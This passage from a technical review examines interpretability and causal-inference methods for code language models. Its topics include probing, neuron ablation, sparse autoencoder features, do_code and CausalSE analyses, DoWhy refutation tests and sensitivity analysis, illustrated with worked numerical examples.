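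Under the "flip" meanings, left and right turns trade places. Under the "adversarial" meanings, every command does something else, so that `move` turns the robot left and `turnRight` moves it forward. Here is what happens to a robot that starts facing north, with no obstacles:

| Command | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing north | At the start, facing west |
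| `turnRight` | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| `move` | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing south |

The new probes did worse in every case:

| Probe | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small neural network, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

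Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain some of the programs' original meaning. Their probe scored 82.3% for that meaning, but the same kind of probe reached 76.1%, only 6.2 points lower, for meanings that the model had never encountered. Without this control, the 82.3% would have looked like much stronger evidence than it is.

Part of that gap may come from the adversarial task being harder. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five commands turn the robot, up from two originally, so the probe has more turns to follow. The flip avoids this problem because it mostly mirrors the robot's path. But a probe that can read the original direction only needs to swap left and right, so the flip gap would be small even if the model tracked the robot perfectly. The flip gaps, of 1.7 to 5.9 points, are tentative evidence that the model holds some of the meaning.

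The control also ruled out a false positive. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every task with the same program, nine `pickMarker` commands in a row. Probes could score well in this phase because there was so little to learn. They scored equally well with the flipped meanings, so the gap disappeared, as it should for a model that had learned almost nothing.

Because Jin and Rinard intervened on the language, not the activations, their experiment doesn't test whether the model uses this information to choose its next command. They mention an earlier study that did run such a test, on a transformer trained on Othello games. Its researchers edited the board position in the activations, and the model's next moves fitted the edited board.

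*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) applies a similar test to programs in which variables refer to one another, such as `a = 5`, `b = a`, `c = b`. The model, trained to output the value of one variable, reached 99% accuracy by the end of training. To find where the model holds the value of `c`, a researcher could change the 5 to a 7, run the model on the new program, and copy one component's activations into the run on the original. If the model then outputs 7, that component carries the value that determines the answer.

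### What can researchers learn by only observing?

Many studies of larger models examine the activations without changing them. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared attention maps with the relations in syntax trees. An attention map records how strongly an attention head draws on each token when it processes another. The study tested models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs.

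Anand and colleagues found that earlier studies had overestimated how much syntax attention captures. Those studies counted only attention values above 0.3, which are fewer than 0.5% of all values. The remaining links usually matched the syntax tree, but the best-matching heads mostly linked each token to the next one, which is nearly always related to it. With a threshold of 0.05, the best head in a layer captured at most about 40% of the syntactic relations and 55% of the data-flow relations, which connect variables whose values depend on one another.

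They conclude that the models encode relations among keywords and punctuation, and relations among identifiers, but not relations between the two groups. For example, `var1` is in a different syntactic position relative to `if` in `if var1:` than in `if var1 == var2:`, but the activations did not contain enough information to tell such cases apart reliably.

Surprisingly, larger models seemed to encode less syntax than smaller ones, but the attention comparison uses only one head per layer. If a large model divides syntactic relations among several heads, each head will capture fewer of them, even if the heads together capture more. The tests on the residual stream avoid this problem, but they too measure only whether information is present in a particular form.

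*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* sorted the tokens of 30,000 code snippets into 350 clusters, which the researchers then labelled. One cluster contains the mathematical functions `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. In 328 of the 350 clusters from CodeBERT's last layer, at least 90% of the tokens shared a syntactic label.

This evidence that the model organises code by syntax is weaker than it sounds, because the clusters covered only half of the possible labels. The paper also removed very frequent tokens, such as `int` and `{`, before clustering. Identifiers probably make up much of what was left, and if they make up most of it, many clusters will consist almost entirely of identifiers by chance. A useful baseline would be the number of clusters that pass the 90% test when the tokens are randomly shuffled among them.

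Fine-tuning the model on a new task changed the clusters considerably. They covered 76% of the labels after training on syntax labels, but only 13% after training to recognise programming languages, although the second figure counts the labels of all six languages in the task. As with CodeQ's rationales, the clusters from one version of a model may therefore not apply to a fine-tuned version.

### Do neurons that respond to Java matter for Java?

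One study shows clearly why observation needs to be followed by intervention. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that specialise in one programming language. They first tried a method from research on natural language, which selects neurons that are often active for one language and rarely for the others. They then set the selected neurons to zero and counted the problems the model solved within three attempts:

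| Neurons set to zero | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 49.4% | 46.3% | 34.8% | 40.9% |
| Selected for Java | 45.0% | 51.5% | 47.8% | 33.9% | 49.5% |
| Selected for Python | 39.1% | 39.4% | 42.8% | 29.4% | 26.0% |
| Selected for JavaScript | 44.2% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 31.2% | 47.1% |

Removing the model's "Java neurons" slightly increased the number of Java problems it solved. Removing its "Python neurons" lowered its score by 3.6 points in Python but 14.9 in JavaScript. The neurons' activity correctly showed when they respond, but not how they affect the model's performance.

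*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the same selection method to Llama 3.1. It found language-specific neurons for most languages, but not for Java or C#, which the model represents much like other languages. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that even these neurons may not have language-specific effects.

Yin and colleagues developed a score that multiplies a neuron's activity by how strongly a small change in that activity would affect the model's loss. They report that removing the neurons with the highest scores for one language sharply reduced performance in that language but had little effect on the others. The drops are not directly comparable between languages because the method selected 4,656 neurons for Python and only 315 for Go.

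### Is there a feature for correct code?

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as Python syntax and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few features chosen from a much larger set.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2b that might indicate the model was about to write correct or incorrect code. They gave the model Python problems with tests, recorded its activations just before it began to answer, and selected the features that differed most between solved and failed problems.

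They describe one feature as a reliable alarm for errors, with an F1 score of 0.821. This score combines the share of errors it catches (98.5%) with the share of its warnings that are right (70.3%). But the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 116 correct and 272 incorrect programs, which would mean the feature flagged about 381 of the 388 programs. Flagging every program would have given an F1 score of 0.824, so the alarm seems to have no practical use.

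The interventions are more informative. Tahimic and Cheng found that adding a feature associated with correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. If the test set was the size these percentages suggest, that is 11 programs fixed and 17 broken. Lucchetti and Guha tested only programs that the model already got wrong, so their results don't show how many correct type predictions their vector would break.

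Tahimic and Cheng also altered the weights so that the model could no longer write this feature into the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature unrelated to correctness. Their conclusion that the feature is necessary for generating code is fair, but the result doesn't show that the feature represents correctness. The altered model often wrote only comments or nothing, and the feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment markers, so the model may need it to write any program, correct or not. The control came from the first layer and the feature from the sixteenth, so a comparison with equally active features from the same layer would be fairer.

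Adding the feature also shifted the model's attention towards the tests in the prompt and away from the problem description. Tahimic and Cheng advise developers to put more weight on tests than on descriptions. But in Gupta and colleagues' experiments on HumanEval+, deleting the description hurt performance far more than deleting the examples. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, but deleting part of a prompt tests more directly whether that part matters.

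### Why does a model fail at a task that one of its parts can do?

Code models sometimes write the wrong number of closing brackets. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied this error in seven models with up to seven billion parameters. Their prompts ended in nested calls, such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing brackets. The tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model must choose the right token.

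Every head and neuron adds something to the score of each possible next token. Rai and colleagues calculated these contributions separately and counted how often each component gave the right token a higher score than the other three. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 were at least 70% accurate for exactly one number of brackets, and only one head was that accurate for all four numbers. That head chose correctly almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison is biased towards the head if the full model had to choose from its whole vocabulary rather than from four tokens.

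The head relied mainly on the name of the function whose bracket was still open. Anand and colleagues found this kind of relation, between punctuation and an identifier, missing in other models. A model may encode such a relation poorly in general and still have a head that uses it for one task.

Rai and colleagues explain the errors as interference, in which less reliable components outweigh the reliable ones. With invented scores for a prompt that needs three brackets, it might look like this:

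| Contribution | To `)))` | To `))` |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| All other components | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Total with the reliable head multiplied by 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Multiplying the outputs of the most reliable components by between 1.1 and 2 raised some models' accuracy on the bracket task from 0% to around 100%, without reducing performance on HumanEval. This is strong evidence that these models already contained components that could solve the task, at least for prompts built from this one template.

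It also shows why an effect inside the network does not reveal how the model usually reaches an answer. In the models that failed, the reliable components were present but did not determine the output. In a model that succeeds, removing the best head might change nothing, because other components may also raise the right token's score. To find out how a model normally reaches an answer, researchers would have to measure the components' contributions on ordinary programs, without amplifying any of them, and then remove them singly and in groups.

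## How far can these explanations be trusted?

When researchers edit a network's activations, they run the same program through the same weights twice, so nothing about the program can explain a difference in the output. Many black-box experiments on code models share this advantage, including some that adjusted for a long list of confounders.

### Is adjustment needed at all?

Suppose a researcher gives a frozen model every snippet in a corpus under both conditions, for instance before and after renaming the variables. Write Yᵢ(0) and Yᵢ(1) for the two cross-entropies on snippet i. The effect on that snippet is the difference between them, and the average treatment effect is the mean of the differences:

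ATE = (1/N) · Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

| Method | Original names | New names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Long | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The average effect is 0.2. The methods differ from one another by far more than that, but each method's length, author and difficulty are the same in both columns, so they cancel when one column is subtracted from the other. The calculation needs no causal graph or propensity scores.

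Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If cross-entropy has a standard deviation of 1 across methods, comparing two separate groups of 100 gives a standard error of 0.14. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.02.

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues justify CausalSE partly by "the impossibility of observing the same object of study" under different treatments, and list code generators among their examples. This is true of developers, who can't solve a task afresh once they have solved it with another tool. But a frozen code generator can be given the same task under each treatment, and their own experiment gave every snippet all three prompts. The output still varies randomly, and they reduced this variation by averaging five completions per prompt.

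The same reasoning applies to do_code's corpus of buggy methods and their corrections. The two versions of a method share everything the fix didn't change, such as the project and the method's purpose. Any property that the fix did change, such as length, is a mediator, so adjusting for it would be a mistake.

Palacio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that confounders produced the association between bugs and cross-entropy in this experiment. For the six-layer GPT-2, the cross-entropies on buggy and fixed code had a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.67, while the adjusted effect was only −0.0002. But the distance measures how little the two distributions overlap, and the effect is a difference in cross-entropy, so the distance can be large even when the effect is tiny.

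Bootstrapping can make this mismatch extreme. In the example they plot, Palacio and colleagues resampled the methods many times before computing the distance. If they did the same here and compared the resampled means, those means would hardly vary, because the corpus is large. With 30,000 methods in each group and a standard deviation of 1, each group's resampled means would have a standard deviation of about 0.006. If the two groups' means differed by 0.03, the resampled means would barely overlap and the distance would be close to 1, even without a confounder. Comparing the raw difference in means with the adjusted one is a better test of confounding, since both have the same unit.

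Adjustment is still necessary when the two conditions contain different code, as in comparisons of bug-prone and normal lines. The clone experiments are also observational, because nobody chose how many edits separate the two methods in a pair. Pairs with many edits may therefore differ from pairs with few in other ways.

Experiments on network size have a different problem because they compare few models. Testing do_code's three sizes of GPT-2 on thousands of methods produces thousands of measurements, but only three values for the number of layers. The models also differ in their random starting weights and may differ in how long they trained, because Palacio and colleagues stopped training when the cross-entropy had not improved by at least 0.01 over five epochs (passes through the training data).

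Suppose retraining the same design changes its average cross-entropy by about 0.05. A gap of 0.05 between one model of each size could then be due to chance, even if the large test set makes the p-value tiny. Researchers would have to train several models of each size and count each model as one observation.

Missing data can also reintroduce bias. Suppose a researcher scores only completions that parse, and a new prompt makes the model attempt harder solutions, which parse less often. The scored completions then come from different sets of tasks under each prompt, so they are no longer properly paired. To avoid this, the researcher can count unparseable code as a failure, or at least drop both completions in a pair when either fails to parse.

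### What do the refutation tests detect?

In 2020, Sharma and colleagues presented DoWhy as a library that makes causal inference accessible to non-experts by automatically testing many assumptions. They were more careful in their 2021 paper, writing that analysts can validate causal assumptions only "to the extent possible" because observational studies have no ground truth to compare with. Mendez warns that DoWhy can stress-test the assumptions but cannot prove them.

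A small case shows how much the tests can miss. Take the earlier example of 100 buggy and 100 fixed methods, in which 80 of the buggy methods and 20 of the fixed ones are long. Long methods have a cross-entropy of 3, short ones have 1, and bugs have no effect. This time, suppose nobody recorded the length. The estimated effect of bugs is the raw difference, 1.2, and it is entirely wrong. On average, the tests would give these results:

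| Test | Result needed to pass | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels "buggy" and "fixed" (placebo) | 0 | 0 |
| Add a coin toss as a confounder | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Keep a random 80% of the methods | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Replace the cross-entropy with random numbers | 0 | 0 |

The false estimate passes all four tests. Shuffling the labels spreads the long methods evenly over the two groups, so it removes the confounding along with the treatment. The coin toss is unrelated to length, so the buggy methods are still longer among both the heads and the tails. A random subset has the same imbalance as the full data. The last test, which DoWhy's *4. Refute the obtained estimate* lists as the dummy outcome, removes the link between length and cross-entropy.

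The random covariate test can't assess sensitivity to unobserved confounding, which is what Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues use it for, because the covariate is unrelated to every other variable. The test can only reveal an unstable estimation method, as it did with their matching estimates.

The tests also catch some bad estimates and miss very similar ones. When Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues used prompt size as an instrument, their implausible estimate for the instruction prompt passed both tests, but an equally implausible one for the docstring prompt failed both. Adding a random covariate cut the docstring estimate from 0.14 to 0.036, and a placebo still had an effect of 0.035.

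### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn the result. In the simplest case, where the confounder adds the same amount to the outcome in both groups, the bias is:

bias = (effect of the confounder on the outcome) × (difference in its frequency between the groups)

In the example, a method's being long adds 2 to the cross-entropy, and long methods are 60 percentage points more common among buggy methods than among the others. The bias is therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, equal to the entire estimate.

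In a real study, the researcher doesn't know these two numbers but can calculate how large they would have to be to explain away the estimate. If the estimate is 0.3, a confounder that adds 1 to the cross-entropy would have to be 30 percentage points more common in one group, and one that adds 0.5 would have to be 60 points more common. The researcher can then compare this with the measured confounders. If the strongest of them adds 0.5 and differs by only 5 points, it could cause a bias of 0.025, so an unmeasured confounder would have to cause twelve times as much. Such a confounder could still exist, but a critic would have to suggest what it might be.

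DoWhy can do a version of this calculation. The PyWhy documentation lists two methods based on partial R², alongside the simulated confounder that do_code used. Partial R² is the share of the remaining variation that a confounder would explain once the measured variables have explained what they can. For linear regression, a common summary is the robustness value:

RV = ½ · (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df

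Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. A confounder that explains this share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome is strong enough to reduce the estimate to zero, but one that explains less of both is not.

The formula matters for research on code because the corpora are so large. With t = 5, the robustness value is 39% at 100 degrees of freedom and only 4.9% at 10,000. The two results have about the same statistical significance, but a much weaker confounder could overturn the second. A tiny p-value from tens of thousands of methods is therefore little protection against confounding.

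Many of do_code's estimates are close to zero, and for these the refutation tests are even less informative, because the placebo and the real treatment both produce estimates near zero whether or not the method works. Palacio and colleagues also trained a GRU, an older kind of network that reads code one token at a time. For this network, the simulated confounder reversed the sign of the estimated bug effect, from −0.000023 to 0.000015. The reversal hardly matters, since both numbers are practically zero, but it shows that asking whether an estimate "stayed the same" makes little sense at this scale.

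A null result needs a positive control, a case where an effect is known to exist. To test the statistics, one could add 0.05 to the cross-entropy of every buggy method and check whether the analysis detects the increase. To test the whole experiment, including the outcome measure, one could replace a tenth of the tokens before each scored position with random ones. If do_code showed no effect of that either, its null result for bugs would be very weak evidence that bugs have no effect. A hidden confounder can also cancel a real effect, so a sensitivity analysis should estimate how large an effect could have been missed.

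### What if the causal graph is wrong?

Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of do_code's explanations depends heavily on the causal graph. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues warn that a single reversed or missing arrow can change which variables a researcher should adjust for. Both teams support their graphs with correlations, which are poor evidence for the direction of an arrow. A variable can correlate with treatment and outcome because it causes both, because it carries the effect from treatment to outcome, or because both cause it. Adjusting for the variable is right in the first case but usually wrong in the other two.

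CausalSE's most elaborate graph treats the length of the generated code as an effect modifier, a variable on which the size of the effect depends. An effect modifier should be fixed before the treatment, but the treatment here is the prompt, which changes how much code the model writes. Comparing only outputs of equal length would mean comparing different kinds of task under each prompt.

Drawing the causal graph still has an advantage over leaving the assumptions unstated, because critics can see which arrow they disagree with and repeat the analysis without it. Researchers can make such comparisons themselves by reporting the estimate under every graph they consider plausible. A single graph is not enough, because switching the subword count from confounder to instrument in the clone experiments changed the effects by a factor of several hundred.

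An instrument is the variable most easily misused, because an error in the graph can be magnified. Suppose one extra unit of the instrument raises the treatment by π and also raises the outcome directly by γ, while one unit of treatment raises the outcome by β. The outcome then rises by βπ + γ, and the Wald estimator divides this by π:

(βπ + γ) / π = β + γ/π

The estimate is wrong by γ/π, the subword count's direct effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the number of edits. Suppose edits between clones have no effect on the outcome (β = 0), and 100 extra subwords add 20 edits and directly raise the outcome by 0.1. The estimate is then 0.1/20 = 0.005 per edit. If the same 100 subwords add only 2 edits, the false effect is ten times as large, 0.05, although the direct effect is the same. do_code, by Palacio and colleagues, describes the correlation between the subword count and the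 treatment as subtle, so even a small direct effect could distort the result.

A researcher can measure how strong an instrument is, but a strong instrument may still be invalid. Mendez, in *A Beginner's Guide to Causal Inference with DoWhy in Python*, uses subway disruptions as an instrument to estimate how working from home affects productivity. Disruptions predict working from home very well, with an F-statistic of 293. If disruptions also affect productivity by making the remaining commuters late and tired, the instrument is invalid, but the F-statistic would be just as high. Even a valid instrument makes the estimate less precise. Here the estimated effect is 0.89, with a standard error of 0.33.

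Some invalid instruments can still be detected by looking at cases where the treatment doesn't vary. If the instrument predicts the outcome there, it must be connected to the outcome by some route other than the treatment. Prompt size fails this check in the Galeras study, where it correlated with accuracy even within each type of prompt, so it isn't a valid instrument for the choice of prompt in an experiment like this. Using both word count and vocabulary size, as CausalSE does, doesn't help, because both come from the same text and are likely to be invalid for the same reason.

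### Does an effect explain the model or the data?

Even a correct causal effect can be a fact about the code rather than about the model. Suppose a method has 20 code tokens, which the model predicts at 1 bit each, and 10 comment tokens at 3 bits each:

| | Code tokens | Comment tokens | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With comments | 20 × 1.0 | 10 × 3.0 | 1.67 |
| Without comments, code equally easy | 20 × 1.0 | | 1.00 |
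| Without comments, code harder | 20 × 1.2 | | 1.20 |

Removing the comments seems to help the model in both cases, but only because comments are harder to predict than code. In the last row, the model becomes worse at predicting the code. The edit did cause the average effect, but that effect is a misleading guide to whether the model uses comments.

Researchers can avoid this by scoring only the tokens that appear in both versions. They can also run a simple reference model, such as an n-gram model, on the same pairs. If the code model's cross-entropy rises by 0.5 and the n-gram model's rises by 0.4, most of the increase probably comes from the text being less predictable.

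The scores for programming concepts may also reflect the training data more than the model. Palacio and colleagues found similar patterns of error in a GPT-2, the GRU and an RNN, a simpler network that also reads code one token at a time. Brackets and other block symbols were among the best-predicted categories in all three. They suggest that the frequency of each category in the training data partly explains such differences. This is plausible because all three networks learned from the same Java corpus, and it would mean that the pattern mainly reflects Java. One could test this by training the same architecture on corpora with different proportions of loops and operators.

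The intervention also limits what Palacio and colleagues can conclude. In their summary, they state that Type II clones in the *training* data affect the models' performance, but they varied the clones in the test data, after training. The experiment can show how a trained model responds to differences between clones, but not what would happen if the clones were removed from its training set.

### Which claims does each kind of evidence support?

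Joshi and colleagues propose a general remedy in their position paper of February 2026. They ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which explanations fit the evidence equally well and so form an "equivalence class". They give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can be distinguished with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

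In the comment example, too, average cross-entropy can change by the same amount whether the model ignores comments or uses them but predicts them poorly. More data of the same kind will not distinguish these explanations, but measuring cross-entropy only on the code tokens that appear both with and without comments will. Similarly, if every bug fix in a corpus also replaces a rare name with a common one, no analysis of that corpus can separate the effect of correctness from that of familiar names. Researchers would need fixes that introduce rare names and edits that introduce common names without fixing anything.

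Joshi and colleagues write about activations, and their running example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Applied to the prediction of types in code, their rules look like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer predict which type the model will choose | The choice is readable from that layer | Whether the model uses that information |
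| Changing those activations changes the chosen type | The edit has this effect on the programs tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it works on new programs |
| For one program, a specified change would have produced the right type | The change would have worked in this run | Whether it would work for any other program |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They call this a pilot study and do not say that the papers' findings are unreliable. They rated the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the result measures imprecise language better than it measures false conclusions. The audit was not about do_code and related methods, but phrases such as "statistical understanding" also risk being read as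 stronger than the evidence.

Joshi and colleagues' doubts about counterfactuals need some qualification for code. An earlier question was whether a model would have given a closing bracket a higher probability without the bug. If "without the bug" means the developer's corrected version, a researcher can run that version through the same frozen model and measure the probability. But a bug can have several fixes. One may change a function name and another may add a check, and the bracket may get a different probability after each, so the question has a definite answer only for a particular edit.

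Some researchers would object that they do not need all this. Joshi and colleagues discuss the view of Nanda and others that interpretability methods should be tested on well-chosen practical tasks. A team choosing between two prompts can indeed try both on its own programming tasks and keep the better one. But it needs an explanation if it wants to know whether the same prompt will work next month, on another project or with another model. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere.

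### Do the results apply to current models?

Most of the models in do_code are small networks that Palacio and colleagues trained on Java methods, with inputs adjusted to 300 tokens. The CausalSE experiment used GPT-3. Developers in 2026 use much larger models that read whole files and projects, follow instructions and run tests. A bug that hardly changes a small GPT-2's next-token probabilities might have a far larger effect on a model that can recognise it, or a smaller effect on a model that repairs it.

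Palacio and colleagues argue that causal knowledge can transfer between similar settings if the causal graph keeps its structure and the effect modifiers are alike. They use this to justify applying their assumptions from the Java experiments to the Python masking experiment. But two settings with the same graph can still differ greatly in the size of their effects, because the graph shows only which variables influence which.

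For a change of corpus, there is a formula for transferring the size as well:

p*(Y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(Y | do(t), z) · p*(z)

Suppose removing comments raises a model's cross-entropy by 0.1 on short methods and by 0.5 on long ones. In a corpus with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 0.3. In a company's code, where 90% of the methods are long, it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. The company can calculate this without repeating the experiment, provided that, for each length, removing comments has the same effect in its code as in the original corpus.

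Such reweighting doesn't work for a new model, because the effects on short and long methods may also differ. The only reliable way to know how a new model responds is to test it. Even models of the same generation can respond very differently, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did when Spiess, Devanbu and Barr renamed variables.

do_code's usual outcomes may be impossible to measure on closed commercial models. They require the probability of the token the developer wrote, even if the model gives it a very low probability. A commercial provider may return only the generated text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Researchers could estimate a missing probability by asking for the next token many times and counting, but detecting a small effect this way takes many samples. For example, do_code estimated that fixing bugs changed the GRU's score for block symbols by about −0.0005. If the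 tokens have probabilities around 0.1, detecting a difference of that size would take about 2.9 million samples in each condition, spread over the corpus. Test results are a more practical outcome for closed models, although they measure something different.

### What would ground truth look like?

The most convincing way to check an explanation method is to compare its estimates with effects that researchers have measured directly. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a benchmark for this comparison on ordinary text, *CEBaB* (2022). It contains short restaurant reviews and versions that people edited to change one aspect of the visit (the food, service, ambiance or noise). Other people rated the sentiment of each version.

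Suppose a model predicts four stars for a review that praises the service and two stars for the same review edited to criticise it. The measured effect of the service on the prediction is two stars. CEBaB scores an explanation method on how closely it estimates this effect without seeing the model's prediction for the edited review. This tests whether the explanation is right about the model, rather than whether people find it convincing, as a user survey would.

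Palacio and colleagues and Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues rely on refutation tests and do not compare their estimates with human-written edits the way CEBaB does for restaurant reviews. A version of CEBaB for code would need programmers to change one concept at a time, for instance by replacing a loop with recursion or introducing a bug. Other programmers would check that nothing else had changed. Running the programs would automate part of this check, which is an advantage over restaurant reviews. It would still be hard to change a loop without also changing the code's length or variable names, so the benchmark should include control edits that change only the length or the names.

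Researchers can run a first version of this test for bugs with the data that do_code already uses. The corpus has both versions of each method, so they can measure a model's average paired difference and treat it as the right answer. They can then hide one version of every pair, deliberately biasing the sample by keeping the buggy version of 80% of the long methods but only 20% of the short ones. If propensity-score matching on the remaining methods recovers the paired difference, that is good evidence that it can remove confounding by length. If the researchers then withhold length from the analysis, they can see how wrong the estimate becomes and whether any of the refutation tests detect the error.
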